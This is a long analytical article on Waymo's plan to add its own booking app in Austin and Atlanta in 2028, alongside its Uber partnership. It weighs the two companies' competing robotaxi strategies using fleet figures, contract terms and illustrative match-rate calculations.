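# Waymo's plan to sell rides in its own app in Austin and Atlanta, and what it means for Uber's robotaxi strategy

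## What Waymo announced and how its partnership with Uber works

Waymo and Uber jointly run a robotaxi service in Austin and Atlanta, using cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. Waymo supplies the cars and the system that drives them, and riders can book them only through Uber's app. Waymo plans to start offering rides in its own app in both cities in January 2028. The plan became public on July 24, 2026, and Waymo's co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, explained the reasons for it in early November. For now, the cars are still on Uber, under a contract that reportedly runs to May 2028.

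### The two companies

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and makes the Waymo Driver, the sensors and software that replace a human driver. Outside investors also own part of the company, but Alphabet remained the largest shareholder after a $16 billion funding round in February 2026 that valued Waymo at $126 billion, according to Vimal (2026), in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership*. When Waymo (2024) announced the Austin and Atlanta deal, it was providing just over 100,000 trips a week in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. By November 2026, it had roughly 4,000 vehicles and was providing more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities. It sells the rides itself in most of those cities. Popa (2026), in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*, counted 11 metropolitan areas where Waymo operates without Uber.

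Uber is an aggregator, which means its app sells rides that many separate drivers or companies supply. For most of its history, the suppliers have been people driving their own cars. The industry calls this business "asset-light" because Uber earns money from rides without owning the vehicles. Uber once tried to build its own robotaxis, but by 2020 the project was losing money and had run into legal trouble, and Uber handed it to another startup (Tan, 2025, *Is Waymo friend or foe to Uber?*). Part of that trouble was a lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, which ended in a $245 million settlement before the two companies became partners (Liedtka, 2025, *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta*). Uber now sells rides in other companies' autonomous vehicles (AVs, the wider term that both companies prefer to "robotaxis"). Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in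 August 2026 that AVs were live on Uber in seven cities, with as many as 15 due by the end of the year (Yildirim, 2026, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*).

The partnership began in Phoenix in May 2023, on looser terms than those now in place in Austin and Atlanta. Uber users in Phoenix could get a Waymo for a ride or a food delivery, but riders could also still hail the same cars in Waymo's own app (Waymo, 2023). The industry term for offering the same cars in more than one app is multi-homing. Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026) reported that the Phoenix arrangement ended in May 2026.

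Waymo and Uber made a different deal for Austin and Atlanta, announcing on September 13, 2024 that Waymo would come to both cities "only on the Uber app", with a fleet that would grow to hundreds of cars. Waymo said at the time that a limited number of early riders in Austin would use its own app before the service moved to Uber's, so January 2028 would not be the first time anyone in Austin has booked a Waymo directly.

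Austin opened to Uber riders on March 4, 2025, with a 37-square-mile service area from Hyde Park through downtown to Montopolis, according to Uber's launch notice (2025). Atlanta followed on June 24, 2025, with 65 square miles. Austin had 100 cars by then, according to the Atlanta launch notice, *Atlanta* (Maredia, 2025). By April 2026, Austin had 300 cars and 130 square miles, and the cars had driven 10.7 million miles there without a human driver (Axios, *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like*, 2026). The Atlanta cars had driven 5.4 million such miles by the end of March 2026 (Axios, *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026). Both services are well past the pilot stage but are a modest part of Waymo's business. Austin's 300 cars in April equal about 7 or 8 percent of the roughly 4,000 that Waymo had nationwide in November.

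### Who does what

Uber does more in the partnership than provide the app. Under the 2024 announcement, it also manages and dispatches the fleet, which means it decides which car answers each request and is responsible for the depots where the cars go between trips. Uber contracts the depot work to Avomo, which stores, cleans and maintains the cars, according to Engadget's *Waymo and Uber's Austin robotaxi expansion begins today*, published at the Austin launch. Companies like Avomo are called fleet operators. They charge, clean, repair and park the cars, and don't have to own the app or the driving system.

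| Task | Who does it in Austin and Atlanta |
|---|---|
| Supplying the cars (electric Jaguar I-PACEs) | Waymo |
| Driving | The Waymo Driver, which Waymo tests and operates |
| Watching the cabin and helping riders during a trip | Waymo, through in-car cameras and a support team; riders can also contact Uber's support in the app |
| Roadside assistance | Waymo |
| Taking the booking and choosing the car | Uber |
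| Setting the fare | Uber, at its ordinary rates |
| Charging, cleaning, repairs and parking | Uber, through Avomo |

A rider who gets a Waymo through Uber pays Uber's normal rate for the type of ride requested and sees the price up front. The price is the same as with a human driver, but the app does not ask for a tip after a robotaxi ride. So in Austin and Atlanta, Waymo does not offer riders its own price, as it can in cities where it runs the app.

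The depots matter for what happens in 2028 because Uber looks after Waymo's cars. If Waymo already had its own garages and cleaning crews in Austin, it could open its app there without changing who maintains the cars. Neither company has said publicly who will do that work once Waymo sells rides itself.

### How a request turns into a Waymo ride

Uber runs what it calls a "hybrid network" in Austin and Atlanta, filling ride requests with both human drivers and robotaxis.

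Riders in Austin and Atlanta may be matched with a Waymo when they request an UberX, Uber Comfort, Uber Comfort Electric or Uber Electric (called Uber Green in the Austin launch notice) in the Uber app. Requests for larger cars, shared rides or the premium service are never matched with one. According to Uber's information page for riders, *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*, the service runs around the clock and takes up to four passengers, but it excludes trips to or from either city's airport and bookings from teenagers' accounts. The trip must also be within Waymo's service area.

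If the request qualifies and a Waymo is close enough, the Uber app offers it to the rider, who can accept or switch to a human driver. If the rider accepts, the Jaguar sets off, and it shows the rider's initials on its roof dome when it arrives. The rider unlocks it from the app and has seven minutes to get in.

Uber says on its Austin page that riders cannot request a Waymo directly. The most they can do is turn on a preference for autonomous vehicles in the settings, which raises the odds of getting one on later trips. Waymo says much the same in its FAQ, adding that requests made near an available car get priority and that it cannot guarantee one. Uber's pages are not quite consistent on whether the preference is optional. The launch notices present it as a way to improve one's chances, while Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) describes riders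 opting in and then accepting the match, where "opting in" could refer to either the setting or the offer on the screen.

Even riders who want a Waymo will often get a human driver, probably because so few Waymos are nearby. Three hundred cars spread over 130 square miles is a little over two per square mile, even if none are charging or already carrying a passenger. Human drivers fill the gaps, which helps riders who only want to get across town but frustrates those who want a Waymo in particular. Mawakana's complaint in November was about the second group.

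### July to November 2026

On Friday, July 24, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people, that Waymo had discussed internally whether to end its partnership with Uber. It also reported that Waymo had notified Uber of its plan to enter Austin and Atlanta independently in January 2028, when the contract permits, and that the companies had disputes over service and money. Reuters covered the report that day but could not verify it or immediately reach either company. Uber's shares fell by about 4 percent.

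An Uber spokesperson then confirmed part of the story, telling CNBC and Bloomberg the same day that Waymo had given notice that it would launch its own app in both cities in January 2028, "alongside their existing deployment with Uber". Uber also said the current fleet will stay on its platform through at least May 2028, when the present contract ends, according to the Bloomberg article, which Transport Topics carried as *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

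Waymo has given notice that riders will have a second way to book, and Uber has confirmed it. The same day's report that people inside Waymo have talked about leaving Uber altogether, however, rests on the *Financial Times*'s unnamed sources. According to Vimal's summary of the newspaper's account, Waymo plans at first to take direct bookings alongside Uber, as it already does in Nashville with Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Waymo has not ruled out a complete separation later. Its statement to the newspaper about giving riders "a choice in how they experience this technology" fits either outcome.

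Little changed over the next three months. In a late August story about Atlanta's drivers, Axios treated it as settled that Waymo would launch its own app there in early 2028.

Waymo co-CEO Mawakana spoke to Emily Chang on Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit*, and Bloomberg published its report on November 4, 2026. She said that partnering in the early days, when Waymo lacked scale, had been "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders, who could not tell whether a Waymo would come. She said Waymo wanted a direct relationship with riders, but also called the work with Uber "a really important part of our journey". Uber told Bloomberg that Waymo had decided to leave out a filter for requesting only autonomous vehicles. If Uber is right, Waymo helped create the uncertainty that Mawakana complained about. Uber also told TechCrunch that it would keep carrying Waymo's cars for as long as the two companies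 have an agreement. Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026) includes both of Uber's replies.

In November, Waymo explained a plan that had been public since July, with a January 2028 date that Uber had already confirmed. The announcement did not end the partnership, though headlines probably led many readers to think it did. The technology site Slashdot ran the Bloomberg story as *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), although its summary correctly described the end of an exclusive arrangement in 2028. Ubergizmo reported in its headline that the whole partnership was ending, and its text called January 2028 "newly announced". The confusion began in July, when the Chinese outlet IT之家 headlined its article *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), roughly "Waymo plans to enter two robotaxi markets independently, abandoning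 cooperation with Uber", but reported in the first paragraph that Waymo would stay on Uber until May 2028. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) described the plan correctly on November 6 and noted that Uber was still the only app for booking a Waymo in either city.

### What the exclusivity covers

"Exclusivity" here means the contract term under which riders in Austin and Atlanta can book Waymo's cars only through Uber. The 2024 announcements presented it as a restriction on Waymo, and *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* (Lung, 2024) likewise describes Uber as the only app for Waymo rides.

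The exclusivity seems to have restricted Uber as well. In the July statement, Uber's spokesperson said that Waymo's move would end the exclusivity and "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities", which Uber would be prepared to do. The word "allow" suggests that Uber was not already free to do this. The agreement probably barred Waymo from offering its Austin and Atlanta cars in any other app, and barred Uber from offering any other company's robotaxis in those cities. The contract is not public, so this is an inference from one sentence, but it is hard to read that sentence any other way.

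The restriction applies only in Austin and Atlanta. Elsewhere, Waymo competes directly with Uber, including in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Uber signs up other robotaxi companies. The contract also could not prevent other companies from operating in the two cities. Tesla launched a limited robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, days before the Atlanta opening.

Neither company's public statements make clear whether exclusivity ends on a set date or when Waymo launches its app. Uber's spokesperson tied it to the launch, while the *Financial Times* reports that the contract permits Waymo's entry from January 2028. If exclusivity ends on that date, Uber can bring in other suppliers that month whatever Waymo does, but if it ends only when Waymo launches, a delay at Waymo would also hold up Uber.

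### What is known about the other terms

The companies' own announcements set out the division of labour and the rule about booking only through Uber. The January 2028 notice is nearly as certain, because Uber confirmed it. The May 2028 date is a little less certain, since it comes from what Uber has told reporters. Bloomberg reports that the cars will stay through "at least" May 2028, while Vimal reports that the agreement expires then. Both can be true, because the companies could renew the agreement, though neither has said it will. Uber's November promise to carry Waymo applies only while an agreement lasts.

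It is also unclear how the fleet will operate in the four months from January to May 2028. Uber has said the "current fleet" will stay on its platform. That could mean that the existing cars keep serving only Uber while Waymo adds new ones for its own app, or that one pool of cars takes requests from both apps, as in Phoenix. In a shared pool, every car that someone books directly through Waymo would leave one fewer for Uber riders at that moment.

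The partnership's financial terms are the biggest gap in what is publicly known. An app normally keeps a share of the fare, the commission, when another company supplies the ride, but neither company has disclosed Uber's share or what Uber receives for running the depots. The only public hint is in the *Financial Times* report, which says Uber has argued that the partnership has "unsustainable financial terms". That complaint is surprising from the company that owns the app, and it suggests that Waymo may have negotiated a good deal in 2024, though a party to a dispute would complain about its terms in any case. The commission alone would not show which company does better, because that also depends on utilisation, the number of paid trips each vehicle makes per day. Waymo could give up part of every fare and still benefit if Uber's app kept the cars busy enough.

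## Waymo's case for selling rides in its own app

Waymo has said almost nothing in public about the money, so its case for its own app rests mostly on a few sentences from Mawakana's interview on *The Circuit*, which Slashdot quoted from Bloomberg's report. She said that Waymo partnered with others in the early days "because we didn't have the scale," and that riders then had to ask themselves, "Will I get a Waymo? Will I not get a Waymo?" According to Bloomberg, she also said that customers increasingly want one consistent service from a single app, especially people who know Waymo from San Francisco and other places where it runs its own app.

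Waymo has a good argument for selling rides in its own app, because the same software drives all its cars. In All-In Summit's *Tekedra Mawakana* (2024), an on-stage interview, Mawakana contrasted ordinary cars, whose drivers have different abilities, with Waymo's "one driver learning all the time in unison". Someone who has come to trust that driver in Phoenix can get the same one in Austin, but only through Uber's app, which may send a human driver instead. Relying on Uber for riders made sense when Waymo was new to most of the country. Now many people already know and like Waymo, and Uber's app makes it harder for them to get the car they want.

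### What "crapshoot" referred to

Mawakana used "crapshoot", an American term for anything that depends on luck, to describe only whether the car that came would be a Waymo. She credited the work with Uber as an important part of Waymo's journey. The remarks Bloomberg quoted include no complaints about late cars, bad drivers or a difficult app, and no mention of the two companies' quarrels over routing and cleaning.

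Her remark was in the past tense and was about partnering in the early days, but some of the coverage made it broader. Slashdot's summary has her calling "the current Uber experience" a crapshoot, and Ubergizmo puts "lottery" in quotation marks as though she had said it.

The past tense is a little generous to Waymo, though, because Uber still matches riders in Austin and Atlanta the same way. Waymo knew about the uncertainty when it agreed to this system, and described it publicly from the start. Axios' *Waymo and Uber will bring robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta* (2024) reported that on the day the companies announced the deal, a Waymo spokesperson explained that riders could raise their chances of a match by opting in. Mawakana praised the partnership that day for bringing autonomous rides to more people.

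### How much luck is involved

Neither company appears to have published the share of eligible requests that a Waymo fills. Invented numbers can still show why not knowing whether a Waymo will come bothers some riders much more than others.

If a Waymo served one request in five, and each request were independent of the others, a rider who made five requests would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one Waymo. The chance of getting a Waymo all five times would be 0.2⁵, or roughly one in 3,000.

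Those odds will probably satisfy a visitor who wants to try a robotaxi once, but a commuter who wants one every morning will almost never get through a working week without a human driver. Turning on Uber's preference for autonomous vehicles would help the visitor far more than the commuter. If it doubled the match rate to 40 percent (also an invented figure), the chance of getting at least one Waymo in five rides would rise to 92 percent, but the chance of getting one on all five would still be only 1 percent. The match rate would have to be about 87 percent to give the commuter an even chance of five out of five.

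Real requests are not independent, because people tend to travel from the same places at the same times. If half of all riders lived where a Waymo meets 40 percent of requests, and the other half lived where none ever comes, the average would still be one in five. But only 46 percent of riders would get at least one Waymo in five tries. About 0.5 percent would get one every time, which is many more than in the independent case but still very few. Uneven coverage makes the service more predictable mostly for people who never get a Waymo.

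Waymo has reason to care most about the commuters. In the 2024 interview, Mawakana said "we don't just want people having tourism rides" and talked about San Franciscans who took Waymos to the doctor and local businesses. A match rate of one in five, or even two in five, is too low for a company that wants to be part of people's routines.

### Would a robotaxi button in Uber's app be enough?

Riders in Austin and Atlanta can refuse a Waymo, but the preference setting only improves their odds of getting one, and Uber does not say by how much.

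Uber could give riders more say in whether they get a robotaxi, as it already does elsewhere. In Abu Dhabi, where the Chinese company WeRide supplies the robotaxis, riders can select "Autonomous" from the list of ride types in certain areas and at certain times, according to Uber's Abu Dhabi page. Uber (2025) announced the same option for Dubai in December 2025. Engadget noted that choosing "Autonomous" in Abu Dhabi does not guarantee a driverless car, and some of the cars have a specialist on board, according to Uber's page. But the option is much closer to a direct request than anything Uber offers in Austin.

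This gives some support to Uber's claim that Waymo decided to leave out such a filter, since Uber evidently had no technical obstacle and no objection in principle. But Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, joined Uber's app in Las Vegas on November 16, 2026, in a deal that didn't involve Waymo, and riders there can't pick a Zoox directly either. They request an ordinary ride and may get a Zoox, with better odds if they switch on the preference, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). Perhaps Zoox made the same choice as Waymo, or perhaps Uber likes to mix robotaxis and human drivers in its American cities and Waymo went along with it.

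Neither company has explained why Waymo would have turned down a filter, but the small fleet may be the reason. Riders who chose Waymo would often have faced a long wait or found no car at all, which would have reflected badly on Waymo. Mixing Waymos with human-driven cars hides the shortage, because each Waymo can take a nearby passenger while human drivers pick up everyone else.

The same shortage would affect Waymo's own app. Riders would know they were getting a Waymo, but not how long they would have to wait for one. A robotaxi-only filter in Uber's app would involve the same tradeoff, so it would address Mawakana's crapshoot complaint about as well as a separate app would. If Uber's account of the filter is right, Waymo could ask for one now instead of waiting until 2028.

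Waymo's case for a separate app has to rest mainly on two benefits that a button in Uber's app would not provide, even though the crapshoot remark made the headlines. Someone from San Francisco could land in Austin and use the Waymo app already on their phone, and Waymo would have a direct relationship with its riders.

### Who is asking for a single app

Waymo has so far offered only its own word that riders want one app everywhere. Mawakana said the company had "gotten that feedback from the riders in those markets", but gave no number. It is also unclear which markets she meant. Bloomberg introduced the quotation by referring to riders from San Francisco and other cities with the Waymo app, while EconoTimes took her to mean customers in Austin and Atlanta.

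Feedback from Austin residents would suggest that the current service frustrates its main users, while feedback from San Franciscans would mostly concern their trips away from home. Uber's service excludes rides from the airport, which are among the most common of those trips. People who write to Waymo are also likely to be its keenest customers, since riders who don't mind who or what drives them have little reason to get in touch.

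There is better evidence that Waymo can attract riders without Uber's help. When it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, tens of thousands of people had already signed up for access, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Signing up is free, so this doesn't show how many will become regular customers, but Waymo clearly doesn't need another company's users to get started in a new city.

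### What a direct relationship is worth

Mawakana said it was important for Waymo to have "that relationship with the rider", but did not say what the relationship would bring. Some of the benefits follow from how the service works today, with Uber keeping the customer's account while Waymo supplies the car and the driving. After a Waymo trip in Austin, for example, Uber asks the passenger for a rating in its app. A passenger who leaves a phone in the car has to find the trip in Uber's app and contact Uber's support team.

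| Benefit | What would change with Waymo's own app | Has Waymo given it as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the car | Every request would go to a Waymo | Yes |
| One app across cities | Existing users could book in Austin and Atlanta as they do at home | Yes |
| A direct relationship | Waymo would deal with riders before and after the trip, as well as during it | Yes, in general terms |
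| Pricing | Waymo would set the fare, where Uber now charges its ordinary rates | No, this is an inference |
| Data | Waymo would hold the account, the booking history and the ratings | No, this is an inference |
| Loyalty | Waymo could offer discounts or memberships, and riders might get used to opening its app first | No, this is an inference |
| Support | One company would handle complaints and lost property | No, this is an inference |
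| No commission | Waymo would keep the share of the fare that an outside app takes | No, this is an inference |

Waymo has mostly named benefits to riders, but selling rides in its own app would also benefit Waymo in ways it hasn't named, and those benefits are probably worth a lot. Control over the fare would let Waymo charge more when demand is high or charge less to fill idle cars, neither of which it can do now in Austin or Atlanta. The data advantage is easier to exaggerate. Waymo already has each trip's start and end points, because its cars need them to drive the route. It mainly lacks information about who its customers are, how often they ride, and how often they asked for a car and got a human driver.

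Waymo would also take on costs that Uber now bears or shares, such as the cost of finding customers, processing payments and answering complaints. Waymo would gain from saving the commission only if those costs are smaller than the commission and its cars stay busy enough.

### How Waymo sells rides in other cities

Waymo usually runs the app itself and hires other companies to help with the cars. According to a Bloomberg extract on Slashdot, its partners in operating the vehicles include fleet management companies as well as Uber and Lyft. In London, Waymo has a fleet deal with Moove, according to Electrek. *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that the car-rental company Avis is another partner. Avis has no ride-hailing app, but it can offer Waymo its experience of storing and servicing large numbers of cars.

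This fits what Mawakana said in 2024, when an All-In Summit host asked whether people who could summon a robotaxi directly would still need Uber. Without saying yes, she described building an "AV ecosystem" in which Waymo would rely on specialists, including companies that run ride networks and companies that operate fleets. Waymo has since kept working with fleet operators and become less dependent on ride networks. According to Popa, between the Atlanta launch in June 2025 and July 2026, Waymo announced no new city with Uber and entered six more markets with its own app.

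Nashville is the exception and the closest model for what Waymo plans in Austin and Atlanta. Under Waymo and Lyft's September 2025 plan, riders would first book through Waymo's app, Lyft's app would later offer the same cars, and a Lyft subsidiary would look after the fleet. Lyft does much the same work that Uber does in Austin, but without exclusivity. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, did not sound secure about the deal in November 2025, when he called it a "situationship", slang for a romance without commitment.

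Multi-homing of this kind can last, or it can be a step toward ending the partnership. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars were available in both its own app and Uber's for about three years before the companies ended the arrangement. In Nashville, Waymo has kept investing. Within a week in October 2026, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in total across Nashville, Los Angeles, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The Waymo app is available in all five areas.

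### Has Waymo reached the scale it lacked?

Mawakana's claim about scale could refer to cars, customers or the ability to run depots in a new city. EconoTimes took her to mean Uber's broad base of riders, and Ubergizmo the scale of Uber's operations. Both readings are plausible, but they go beyond the words that Bloomberg quoted. When Waymo made the deal in 2024, it already ran its own app in three cities but had no presence in most of the country.

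Waymo doesn't publish its fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates from around the start of September. The table below gives the ten largest fleets, with areas converted to square miles. Many of the estimates are minimums, so the densities are rough.

| Area | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile | Where riders book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
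| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 330 | 3.6 | Waymo |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 | 7.5 | Waymo |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 345 | 1.4 | Waymo |
| Austin | over 300 | over 150 | 2.0 | Uber |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 100 | 2.0 | Uber |
| Miami | over 200 | 100 | 2.0 | Waymo |
| Nashville | over 100 | 60 | 1.7 | Waymo and Lyft |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | Waymo |
| Orlando | over 50 | 58 | 0.9 | Waymo |
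| Houston | over 50 | 50 | 1.0 | Waymo |

Austin and Atlanta together have about an eighth of Waymo's cars. Both are larger than most of the cities where Waymo sells rides directly, and its cars are spread no more thinly in them. Waymo runs its own app in Miami, which has about as many cars as Atlanta over about the same area, and in Orlando, which has perhaps a quarter as many. So Waymo no longer thinks it needs a big local fleet to sell rides without an aggregator. This evidence suggests that its contract with Uber, rather than fleet size, keeps its app out of Austin and Atlanta.

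The national figures also support the claim that Waymo has outgrown its early position, though it has grown more slowly than Mawakana expected. Waymo went from just over 100,000 trips a week in September 2024 to 250,000 by June 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Uber and Waymo’s commercial robotaxi service is open for business in Atlanta*, and to more than 500,000 by July 2026. In October 2025 Mawakana told a conference audience to expect 1 million a week by the end of 2026, O'Kane reported. In early November 2026, Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in 14 cities and was still providing "more than 500,000" trips a week. It would have had to double that number in eight weeks to reach the target, and the previous doubling took about a year.

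"More than 500,000" is vague, and Waymo may have been well past it by then. California's regulator publishes exact counts, and Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was Waymo's busiest month there so far, after a slow summer. San Francisco and Los Angeles had at least 2,100 of its roughly 4,000 cars. If the cars everywhere else were just as busy, the national total would still have been under 700,000 a week. The million rides a week is almost certainly out of reach this year, and the 4 million trips a month in Herger's title also look too high.

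Missing the target barely weakens the case for a separate app, because Waymo now gives about five times as many rides as when it signed the deal and has opened in several cities without Uber. Zoox is now closer to where Waymo was then. It has just put its cars on Uber's app to reach more riders, while still offering rides in its own app, according to Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026).

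Hubbard also gives a figure that is more awkward for Waymo, whose cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Some empty miles are unavoidable, since a car has to reach its next rider and return to the depot to charge. But having so many gives Waymo a reason to take requests from any source, which in Austin and Atlanta would mean adding its own app while staying on Uber's.

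## Uber's case for one app that carries many robotaxi companies

Uber offers to fill empty cars for every robotaxi company, including Waymo. Khosrowshahi made the case at length on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on August 5, 2026, less than two weeks after Waymo's plan became public. He told analysts that Uber wants to be "the world's leading commercialization platform for autonomous vehicles". Other companies would build the driving systems, and Uber would find the riders and help run the fleets.

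Uber expects many companies to build software that can drive a car safely. Each will have to launch city by city, under local rules, with cars and depots in place. The cars are expensive and earn nothing while parked, so a robotaxi company needs paying riders in each new city from the first day. Uber already has those riders. About 215 million people used its apps each month in the third quarter of 2026, and they made 4.1 billion trips, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). By this argument, most robotaxi companies would do better to join Uber than to gather riders on their own, and riders would need only one app.

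Zoox, which joined Uber's app in November while keeping its own, is good evidence for the part of Uber's argument about riders. As Singh points out in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, Zoox had already developed its own driving system and vehicle, and had ample money with Amazon behind it. But Uber's argument doesn't give a robotaxi company a reason to offer rides only on Uber, so it is compatible with what Waymo plans to do in 2028.

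### Will driving systems go the way of AI models?

Khosrowshahi expects many suppliers because of what happened with large AI models. There are now several leading foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, and a growing number of open ones. A few years ago, he said, many people thought the field would converge on a single model. He called AVs "essentially physical AI" and predicted a similar path for them. He also had examples from the week before the call: the chipmaker Nvidia had released Alpamayo, a driving model that other developers can download and adapt, the British startup Wayve had received a permit in the UK, and Zoox had won approval to expand.

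He also described how newcomers might catch up. Companies such as Waymo, he said, spent years writing rules for their cars, but "end-to-end" models, which learn to drive from huge amounts of data, are quickly replacing that approach. A newcomer would then need data more than years of engineering. Uber is building a fleet of hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors to record ordinary ride-hailing trips, and its AV Labs unit will give the recordings to all of Uber's partners. Each partner would otherwise have to find rare, awkward driving situations itself.

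This makes sense for Uber and is probably a real help to small developers, but it's less clear that it brings them level with Waymo. Khosrowshahi's description of Waymo's software is convenient for Uber and hard to reconcile with Mawakana's description of a driver that is always learning. Waymo also has data from many millions of miles of autonomous driving, including its cars' mistakes, and recordings of human driving can't fully replace that.

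The bigger problem with the comparison is that an AI company can use rented computers to offer a new model worldwide the day it is ready, while a robotaxi company needs cars, chargers, depots and permits in each city before it can carry passengers there. Downloading Alpamayo provides none of these. Safety is another difference, because many people will use a chatbot that is slightly worse than the best one if it is cheaper, but a regulator should not license a car that is slightly too dangerous.

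Khosrowshahi said that because AVs are "physical, regulated systems", the work of bringing them to market becomes critical, and Uber wants to do that work. This seems right for a newcomer. But the same physical and regulatory obstacles hold back Waymo's rivals, and every year of delay protects Waymo's lead. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in early November, while Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles from all suppliers on Uber by the end of the year, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Based on Bloomberg's estimates for Austin and Atlanta, more than 500 of those 700 are probably Waymos.

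Safety rules could eventually work in Uber's favour. If five driving systems pass the regulators' tests, many passengers may stop caring which one is driving, much as few people choose a flight by who made the engines. They would choose by price and waiting time, and an app with all five fleets would usually have the nearest car. This seems a more likely route to the future Uber wants than the spread of downloadable driving models, but it requires several companies to get through the slow process of passing those tests first.

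Even if the comparison with AI models holds, it doesn't settle whose app riders will use. OpenAI and Google make leading models and offer them to the public in their own apps, as Waymo does with its cars in most cities. Khosrowshahi chose Google as his example of an established company that did well out of AI. He said it came late to the market but won through its distribution and brand, and he thinks Uber will do the same with robotaxis. But Google also built its own AI models, while Uber gave up its self-driving project in 2020 and has to rely on other companies' driving systems. In San Francisco, Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, is the closest match to it because it has both a driving system and a popular app.

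### What human drivers add

A separate and better argument is that Uber's hybrid network has both human drivers and AVs, so a rider should always get a car, whether or not a robotaxi is free. Khosrowshahi named this kind of platform as one of Uber's six strategic areas on November 4, 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Misses Estimates Even as Rideshare, Delivery Trips Soar*. PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* also quotes him calling the mixture a "hybrid future".

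Suppose, for illustration, that riders in a city request 1,000 rides an hour on a weekday afternoon and 4,000 an hour late on Saturday night, and each car can complete two rides an hour. The afternoon requires 500 cars and Saturday night requires 2,000. A company with only robotaxis can buy 2,000 and leave three-quarters of them parked for much of the week, or buy 500 and turn away three out of four riders on Saturday night, perhaps by raising the price until they give up. If the same 500 robotaxis are on Uber, they can stay busy all week while human drivers handle the extra demand on Saturday. Those drivers bring their own cars and Uber doesn't pay them when they aren't working, so it costs Uber very little to have them available for busy periods.

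Human drivers can also go where robotaxis can't or don't, such as the airports in Austin and Atlanta or a suburb outside the service area, and they can keep working in weather that takes robotaxis off the road. On Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi said robotaxis have had trouble with things such as school buses, emergency vehicles and large power failures that put out traffic lights. If a problem like this forces a company to stop its fleet, Uber can still send a human driver, but the company's own app can't offer rides until the cars are back.

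The hybrid network doesn't answer Mawakana's complaint, because it guarantees a ride but not a Waymo. It also needs human drivers to stay. In the example above, robotaxis take all the steady afternoon work and leave drivers with Saturday nights, storms and the edge of town. Some drivers would like that, since demand is high at those times, but others couldn't make a living from it and would leave. Uber already has some trouble finding drivers. In *Uber Earnings*, a Morningstar analyst's note, Szumski (2026) calls driver shortages outside the United States a new concern and blames them partly on fuel prices. If the shortages continue, he writes, Uber may have to adopt AVs faster than it would like, which could hurt what it earns per ride. Three hundred robotaxis in Austin are unlikely to make many drivers quit, but several thousand might, and Uber would then have fewer drivers in reserve just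 as the robotaxi companies came to rely on them.

Uber has also been trying to write the hybrid network into law, lobbying in Washington, D.C., and New Jersey for a rule that would make driverless cars share a platform with human drivers, according to Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*. Uber may have more than one motive, and Khosrowshahi talked in August about lawmakers' worries over jobs. Still, Uber wouldn't need a law to bring in robotaxi companies if a mixed network were plainly the best business for all of them.

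### What Khosrowshahi said about Waymo

Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked on the August call about the press reports on Waymo and Uber's plans for Austin and Atlanta. Khosrowshahi called Waymo "a very, very important partner of ours", praised the product, and said the partnership on the ground was still very strong. He also said that Uber wanted to make sure it was "not dependent on one partner", and that it was seeing many new AV companies.

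He was warm but promised little. He said he believed the two companies would keep operating in both cities "next year", meaning 2027, which their contract already covers, but he didn't say what would happen in 2028.

At the end of his answer, he said that robotaxis will spread more slowly than AI has, giving Uber time to develop its other partnerships and "create a competitive playing field with attractive commercials" (meaning deal terms). Uber wants several robotaxi companies to compete for places on its app, so that no single one can demand too large a share of the fare. This is a reasonable aim, especially since Uber reportedly finds its current terms with Waymo unsustainable.

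But this gives a robotaxi company a good reason to keep its own app. If Uber is its only way to reach riders, the company will have to accept whatever terms the competition produces. Waymo and Uber are protecting themselves against each other in much the same way, Waymo by adding a second way to sell rides and Uber by adding more suppliers. So Uber can't easily present Waymo's plan as a rejection of its own strategy, and it mostly hasn't tried.

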